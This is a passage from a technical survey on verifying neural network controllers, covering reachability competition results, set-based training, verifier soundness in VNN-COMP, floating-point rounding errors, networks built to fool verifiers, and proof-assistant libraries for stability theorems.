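| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 6 s | 412 | 135 | not proved |
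| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | 227, smaller starting set | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | unknown | – | unknown |

The quadrotor result is impressive because the system has 12 dimensions, and bound propagation has certified Lyapunov functions only for systems with up to eight. A zonotope with 100 generators in 12 dimensions takes only 1,212 numbers to store, whereas the number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with dimension. But the proof covers only five seconds, and six of the 12 state variables start at exactly zero.

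Splitting the starting set can bring back the exponential growth. CROWN-Reach had to split the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set 100 times narrower in each of the six directions that vary.

The cart-pole is difficult because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds has to pass the reachable set through the network 500 times. CORA succeeded only after shrinking the starting set to 40% of its width in every direction, which leaves 2.6% of its volume.

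No tool solved the docking benchmark, whose speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear limit, but it can't be the only obstacle. CORA's enclosure of the reachable states grew out of control even though simulations looked stable, and JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of starting speeds.

Two benchmarks, an aeroplane with 12 state variables and a double pendulum with a different controller, violate their specifications. The three tools in the table each found a violation in less than seven seconds. CORA looks for violations with ordinary simulations, then encloses the violating run to rule out numerical error.

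The results for VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system related to ACAS Xu, are weaker than its specification requires. The pilot can choose among several accelerations each second, and the aircraft should stay safe whatever the pilot chooses. But the tools assumed that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. A proof for either rule doesn't cover a pilot who doesn't follow that rule every time.

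immrax was the fastest tool on some benchmarks, taking 0.12 seconds for cruise control, but it analyses a different closed loop. It assumes that the network updates the input continuously instead of holding it between readings. With continuous updates, the single pendulum violates its specification, although the other tools proved it safe with sampled updates. For attitude control, the report's table lists a violation by immrax, while its text describes a successful proof.

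### How the competition handles settings

Each team chooses its own tool's settings, often separately for each benchmark. CORA's developers adjusted its parameters for every benchmark. JuliaReach's developers chose an error tolerance, two expansion orders and, where necessary, a way to split the starting set. For the single pendulum, they split it into 12 boxes of unequal size. All the tools run on the same server, and the organisers publish the code so that others can repeat the runs.

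The times don't include the work of finding good settings, which an engineer with a new controller would have to do. The same 12 benchmarks have been in use since 2024, so the teams have had plenty of time to tune their tools to them. Sasaki and colleagues say the aim is not to rank the tools, and that the choice of benchmarks may favour some tools.

In the past year, the tools improved mainly in speed. JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum fell from 40 to 14 minutes after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries, but the set of solved problems barely changed. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

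NNV, a tool that represents sets as "stars", last took part in 2025. According to *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), NNV needed 99 seconds and 1,400 pieces for the single pendulum, and its enclosures were too loose for several harder benchmarks. POLAR did not enter in either year.

### Training controllers to have small reachable sets

The two navigation controllers have the same architecture but very different verification times. The standard one was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the robust one was trained on sets of states instead of individual states. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) introduced this kind of training for standalone networks, and *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) extended it to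 controllers.

Their method trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the long-run reward. It replaces each observed state s with a zonotope that contains every reading within ε of s. Passing this zonotope through the actor gives a set of possible actions, and the system carries out the action at its centre. The critic then produces a set of reward estimates with centre c and generators G. If the target is y, the critic's loss is

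½(c − y)² + (η/ε) ln(width),

where the width is twice the sum of the absolute values in G, and η sets the weight of the penalty. The actor's update has similar penalties on the sizes of the action set and the critic's output set.

Wendl and colleagues report that this let them verify controllers under input perturbations up to nine times larger than for controllers trained with standard reinforcement learning. Nine times is the best case, and standard reinforcement learning is not designed to limit the effect of perturbations.

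In the competition, other teams' tools also did better on the robust navigation controller than on the standard one. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one. JuliaReach and immrax proved only the robust one safe, as did NNV in 2025. This is a single task, but the benefit isn't specific to CORA, which comes from the same research group as the training method.

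However, a small set of actions doesn't guarantee a small reachable set. Consider x⁺ = 1.5x + u with the controller u = −k(x + e), where the reading error e is at most ε in magnitude. For k between 0.5 and 1.5, the state eventually stays within kε/(k − ½) of zero. Lowering k from 1 to 0.6 makes the action less sensitive to errors but raises this bound from 2ε to 6ε. The penalty's weight therefore has to be chosen carefully, because a controller that reacts too weakly lets errors build up.

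### From a fixed time to all time

The quadrotor proof covers only five seconds of flight, whereas a Lyapunov sublevel set covers all future time. A one-step reachable set also covers all future time if it lies inside the starting set, because the same argument then applies at every later step. Such a starting set is called forward-invariant. The zonotope calculation above proves that the set |x| ≤ r is forward-invariant, since it shows that the next state also satisfies |x⁺| ≤ r. Forward invariance guarantees that the system stays inside the set, but not that it settles at the equilibrium.

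Boxes in the original coordinates are rarely forward-invariant. If a pendulum is at the largest permitted angle and still moving outwards, it leaves the box almost at once, whatever the controller does. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, therefore train an invertible neural network T that changes the coordinates. They fix a cube in the new coordinates and adjust T until the closed loop appears to map the cube into itself:

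1. Sample states inside the cube and on its surface, and use gradients to search for states that leave it.
2. Penalise trajectories that go outside a slightly smaller cube within three steps, and train again on the worst cases.
3. Use α,β-CROWN to prove that T(F(T⁻¹(z))) lies in the cube for every z in the cube, where F is one step of the closed loop.

If the last step succeeds, the set of original states that T maps into the cube is forward invariant. The method doesn't change the controller, so a regulator could use it on a controller that a manufacturer has already built.

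In tests published in October 2026, the method succeeded for all 45 controllers: 20 for a pendulum, 20 for a cart-pole and five for a planar vertical take-off aircraft. These systems have two, four and six state variables, and each controller has at most 128 neurons. Song and colleagues also tested the 2024 Lyapunov method from the bound-propagation experiments, which found no invariant set for any of the controllers. This is weak evidence against the Lyapunov method, because it normally trains the controller and V together, and Song and colleagues had frozen the controller.

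The median volume of the invariant sets was 73% of the volume experts had requested for the pendulum, 39% for the cart-pole and only 0.02% for the aircraft. The aircraft's sets are thin and slanted, so they extend about as far as requested in several directions but fill only about 0.3% of the smallest box around them. An engineer would have trouble guaranteeing that the aircraft starts inside such a set.

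A reachable-set tool could help with this by showing that every trajectory from a more convenient starting set enters the invariant set within a few seconds, and that the enclosures up to then are safe. The combined proof would then cover all future time. The invariant set must also avoid every unsafe state, which the training doesn't ensure. One cart-pole set spanned more than four times the requested range of cart positions, so it could have extended past the end of a real track. The proofs are for discretised plants, so a proof for the physical system would also need a bound on how far the state can stray between readings.

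## Tests of the neural network verifiers themselves

Most neural network verifiers return only "verified", so the user has to trust the program, whereas an SDP solver returns a Gram matrix that anyone can recheck in seconds. The best public evidence on how often verifiers' answers are wrong comes from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition in which tools try to prove or refute properties of neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) covers the latest edition, which had 13 tools and 3,373 properties in its main track.

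### How the competition detects wrong answers

In 2025 and 2026, a tool gained 10 points for each property it correctly proved or refuted and lost 150 for each wrong answer. Timeouts and "unknown" scored zero. Under these rules, guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16.

The organisers usually don't know the right answers. If two tools disagree, they run the network on the claimed counterexample to check whether it violates the property. A false proof therefore loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Otherwise it earns 10 points, the same as a correct proof.

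SobolBox estimates a network's range of outputs from inputs it has tried, so its developer calls its "verified" answers high-confidence but unsound. It still received credit for 204 proofs in 2026, and only two penalties. On a benchmark of image generators, it got credit for nine proofs, while no other tool got more than eight.

Some benchmarks are unlikely to expose a false proof. The α,β-CROWN team removed images from the vision transformer benchmark when an attack found a counterexample, and the team warns that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. On this benchmark, the tool ACT received credit for proving all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN came second with 123. There is no evidence that ACT's answers were wrong, but the competition would probably not have detected any errors.

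Rounding also complicates checking counterexamples. Earlier editions of the competition, including 2025, accepted inputs that violated the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so a tool could appear to refute a true property. Since 2026, the input has to meet the limits exactly. The output may still miss by up to 10⁻⁴ and earn full points, but only an exact counterexample can overturn another tool's proof.

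Two verifiers can both receive credit for contradictory answers. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 properties, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, the scoring counted at least one property as both proved and refuted.

### Penalties in 2026

| Tool | Proofs credited | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
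| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 0 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 0 |
| CORA | 878 | 1 |
| ACT | 799 | 10 |
| nnenum | 683 | 58 |
| n2v | 632 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 14 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 2 |

Ladner and colleagues don't separate penalties for false proofs from those for missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer blames its penalties partly on a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The other 12 tools received 180 penalties and credit for 12,948 proofs. Even if all 180 were for false proofs, only about 1.4% of these tools' "verified" answers are known to be wrong, though other false proofs may have gone undetected.

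α,β-CROWN's single penalty was almost certainly for an invalid counterexample. A tool loses points for a false proof only when another tool refutes it, and nobody produced a valid counterexample for that property.

A sentence-classification benchmark accounts for 140 of the 180 penalties, 86 for NeuralSAT and 54 for nnenum. The competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT for 2025, when it finished second, and for 2026, so many of its penalties may be due to the stricter check on counterexamples rather than new bugs. The penalties barely affected its ranking because a negative total on one benchmark counts as zero. NeuralSAT scored zero on two benchmarks and still finished fourth.

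Vibecheck had no penalties and came second, although its developers had an AI model write the code over two months.

SoundnessBench tests for false proofs more directly. The α,β-CROWN team built it with hidden counterexamples that standard gradient attacks tend to miss. In 2026, tools found valid counterexamples for 45 of its 60 properties. Five tools, including α,β-CROWN, each proved between 11 and 14 of the remaining properties and approved none of those 45. NeuralSAT received eight penalties. The five tools' results are good evidence that they have no gross errors on standard ReLU networks, but provide little evidence about rounding.

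Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks. A solution must set every input to exactly 0 or 1, because any other value makes one of the outputs positive, which the property forbids. By continuity, this output is exactly zero at a solution, so the solution satisfies the property with no margin, and numerical errors are more likely to matter than on most networks. CORA's only penalty and all 14 of SuperSimple's came from this benchmark.

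### The Lyapunov benchmark

One benchmark in the main track, LSNC-ReLU, concerns closed-loop stability. It contains a controller and a Lyapunov function V for a planar drone with six state variables, both trained with CT-BaB. A small ReLU network replaces the drone's equations of motion, so the whole closed loop is a ReLU network. Each of the 80 properties concerns a randomly chosen ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂.

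α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 80, proving 68 and refuting 12. NNV refuted nine and PyRAT eight, and no other tool solved any. The α,β-CROWN team designed the benchmark, and CT-BaB trains networks to suit that team's verifier, so Vibecheck's result is the more informative of the two. The 12 refuted properties also show that V fails on some rings even for the simplified drone.

As in the integer-programming experiments, the proofs leave the real equations of motion uncovered. Suppose that the network's prediction F̂(x) of the next state is always within e of the true next state F(x), and that V changes by at most M per unit of distance. If the verifier proves V(F̂(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), then

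V(F(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + Me.

So V is guaranteed to decrease for the true drone only where V(x) > Me/κ. With M = 1, κ = 0.1 and e = 0.001, the guarantee doesn't cover states where V(x) ≤ 0.01. It also requires a proof that the bound e holds at every state, which means bounding the sines and cosines that the replacement was meant to avoid. A tool that can do this could analyse the original equations directly.

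Separate proofs on random rings don't establish a region of attraction either. In discrete time, a trajectory can drop from a verified ring to a lower level that no proof covers, so the rings must cover every level down to a small set around the equilibrium.

Another benchmark, cersyve, contains 12 safety certificates for systems with two to six state variables. It also builds the dynamics into ReLU networks. Three tools solved all 12, proving six and refuting six.

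### Where wrong answers come from

Most verifiers prove a claim about a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so it can represent 2²⁴ but not 2²⁴ + 1. Adding 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ in that order therefore gives 0, while adding 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ first gives 1. The order can depend on the processor and the software library, so the same network can give different outputs on different machines.

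Rounding can also make the verifier's own bounds invalid. In single precision, rounding to the nearest value gives 2²⁴ as an upper bound on 2²⁴ + 1, which is too low. Outward rounding prevents this by rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down, so the upper bound here becomes 2²⁴ + 2.

Branch-and-bound makes such errors more likely to matter because it accepts a box as soon as the bound has the right sign. If the margins on a billion accepted boxes are spread evenly between 0 and 0.01, about 10,000 pass by less than 10⁻⁷, which 32-bit rounding could account for. Most of these would still satisfy the condition, because linear bounds usually leave some slack.

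Linear and integer solvers add tolerances of their own, often around 10⁻⁶. Such a solver bounds an output y by adding up multiples of the constraints. Suppose this gives

y ≤ 5 + rz,

where z ≥ 0 is another variable. If r is at most zero, then y ≤ 5. But the solver may treat r = 10⁻⁶ as zero, and if z can reach 10,000, y could be as high as 5.01. A verifier can fix this by adding the largest possible value of rz to the bound.

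Tolerances on integer variables usually cause false alarms. In the integer encoding of a ReLU, the constraint y ≤ uβ forces the neuron's output y to 0 when β = 0. If the solver accepts β = 10⁻⁵ as zero and u is 10,000, a neuron that should be off can output 0.1. The solver may then report a counterexample that the real network doesn't produce.

Some errors come from misreading the property. The competition's original file format, VNN-LIB 1.0, had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser. The parsers differed slightly, so a tool could correctly prove the wrong statement. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers.

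### Networks built to mislead verifiers

Researchers have deliberately built networks that exploit numerical error. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) efficiently found inputs that disproved two verifiers' claims. They also warned that users had few ways to get sound results, especially for networks running on accelerated hardware. Around the same time, Dániel Zombori and colleagues showed in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* that a theoretically complete verifier can approve a faulty network.

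Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, extend the criticism to verifiers that round outward. Such a verifier correctly bounds the output of the ideal network, which they call theoretical soundness. They prove that interval analysis and its variants lack practical soundness, which means bounding the output that the deployed network computes, whatever the order and precision of its operations. They also built networks that detect how the hardware computes and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

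This matters most if whoever supplies the network has a reason to cheat, such as a manufacturer seeking regulatory approval. It is weak evidence about ordinary controllers because the networks were designed to make tiny errors matter.

Rounding has little effect on the two-neuron pendulum controller from the first section. On the square where |θ| and |ω| are at most 1/6, 32-bit arithmetic changes the torque by at most about 10⁻⁷. With V = (3/2)θ² + θω + ω², a torque error e changes V̇ by (θ + 2ω)e, which is at most √5|e| times the distance from the equilibrium. V therefore still decreases at every state in the square that is more than about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ from the equilibrium. With rounding, the controller still brings the pendulum very close to upright, but the proof no longer shows that it converges exactly.

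### Outward rounding and margins

PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on a CPU. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it ran on a CPU in the 2025 competition. In 2026 it ran on a machine with a GPU, and the developers don't claim that it accounts for rounding there.

A user can also require a margin large enough to cover the rounding in the deployed network. When a computer adds n products wᵢxᵢ, in any order, the rounding error is at most about

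n · u · Σ|wᵢxᵢ|,

where u is 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers. If the terms are 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, this allows an error of about 6, which safely covers the actual error of 1. If a neuron has 64 inputs and the sizes of its terms add up to 10, the error is at most about 4 × 10⁻⁵. The verifier can widen each neuron's bounds by this amount before moving on to the next layer.

This is quick but pessimistic, because the allowances accumulate through the network. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness generally takes significantly more computation. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also considers networks as they actually run, but covers robustness to input changes, not control.

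Rounding matters even more when the network must stay secret. A zero-knowledge proof would let a manufacturer convince a regulator that a network has a property without revealing its weights. In *Azkaban*, Das, Ng and colleagues (2026) point out that these proofs use fixed-point arithmetic, which loses more precision, and that earlier systems overlooked the resulting errors. Their system computes sound intervals throughout. It certifies the fairness and robustness of networks alone, without a plant.

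ACT's developers test the verifier for bugs by running the network on sample inputs and checking that every neuron's value lies within the bounds it computed. A value outside those bounds proves that the verifier has a bug, but the test can miss bugs.

### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier can instead output a proof for a separate, much simpler program to check. For a ReLU network, this can be a list of cases with a short calculation for each. Take the loop x⁺ = 1.5x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 2, and the claim that x⁺ is never above 1:

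- If x ≥ 0, then x⁺ = ½x. Half of the inequality x ≤ 2 gives x⁺ ≤ 1.
- If x ≤ 0, then again x⁺ = ½x, so x⁺ ≤ 0.

The checker must confirm that the cases cover the whole interval and that each calculation is right. It can use exact fractions, so neither rounding nor a bug in the search can make it accept a false claim. Ladner and colleagues cite several efforts to produce such proofs, including one by NeuralSAT's developers, and describe requiring them from every tool in the competition as a longer-term goal.

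The size of these proofs is a serious obstacle for closed loops. Training with CT-BaB divided the planar drone's states into 29 million boxes. Storing the corners of these boxes as 32-bit numbers takes about 1.4 gigabytes, not including any calculations. A file that records only how the boxes were split is much smaller, but the checker has to recompute the bounds on every box, which is most of the original work.

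Sum-of-squares certificates are far more compact for polynomial systems. The 455-row Gram matrix for 12 state variables and degree six takes up less than a megabyte, and ValidSDP can check such matrices inside a proof assistant. But much of this advantage disappears when the control loop contains a neural network. The degree-four matrix for two states and 64 neurons is about 340 megabytes.

### Stability theorems in proof assistants

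Checking every box proves that V satisfies Lyapunov's conditions. Stability then follows from a theorem, which people usually take from a textbook. Proof assistants can now check such theorems too.

Affeldt, Ishiguro and colleagues (2026), in *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover*, built a library for the proof assistant Rocq that includes Lyapunov's theorem. They first had to prove basic facts about differential equations, including when a solution exists for all future time. Lyapunov arguments require this, but it can fail: the solution of ẋ = x² that starts at x = 1 goes to infinity at time 1. They proved that a solution exists for all future time if it stays in a closed and bounded set, as it does inside a suitable sublevel set of the Lyapunov function. The dynamics must also be Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the state causes at most a proportional change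 in its rate of change. ReLU and tanh controllers preserve this property, so the theorem could apply to neural closed loops.

An earlier Rocq project by Damien Rouhling and Cyril Cohen proved LaSalle's invariance principle and applied it to an inverted pendulum, but it assumed the facts about differential equations. Affeldt and colleagues proved all of these facts.

The library was applied to an algorithm that estimates which way is up for a humanoid robot and contains no neural network. The formal proof shows that the estimate converges either to the true vertical or to the opposite direction. In the original mathematical analysis, almost every starting state leads to the true vertical, but the formal proof doesn't yet include this result.

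*Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) provides a similar library for the proof assistant Lean. Its Lyapunov theorem covers continuous, discrete and hybrid systems, and the stability of both sets and single points. The library also contains the small-gain theorem, which gives conditions under which two connected systems are stable together.

Only some of these remedies have been applied to whole neural control loops. LyZNet used dReal, whose interval arithmetic rounds outward, to certify a pendulum with a neural controller, but the proof treats the controller as an exact mathematical function. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) aims to combine proofs about networks and the physical systems around them in one proof assistant. A complete proof for a digital controller would have to cover the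 rounding in the network, the motion of the plant between sensor readings, every box in the search and the stability theorem itself.
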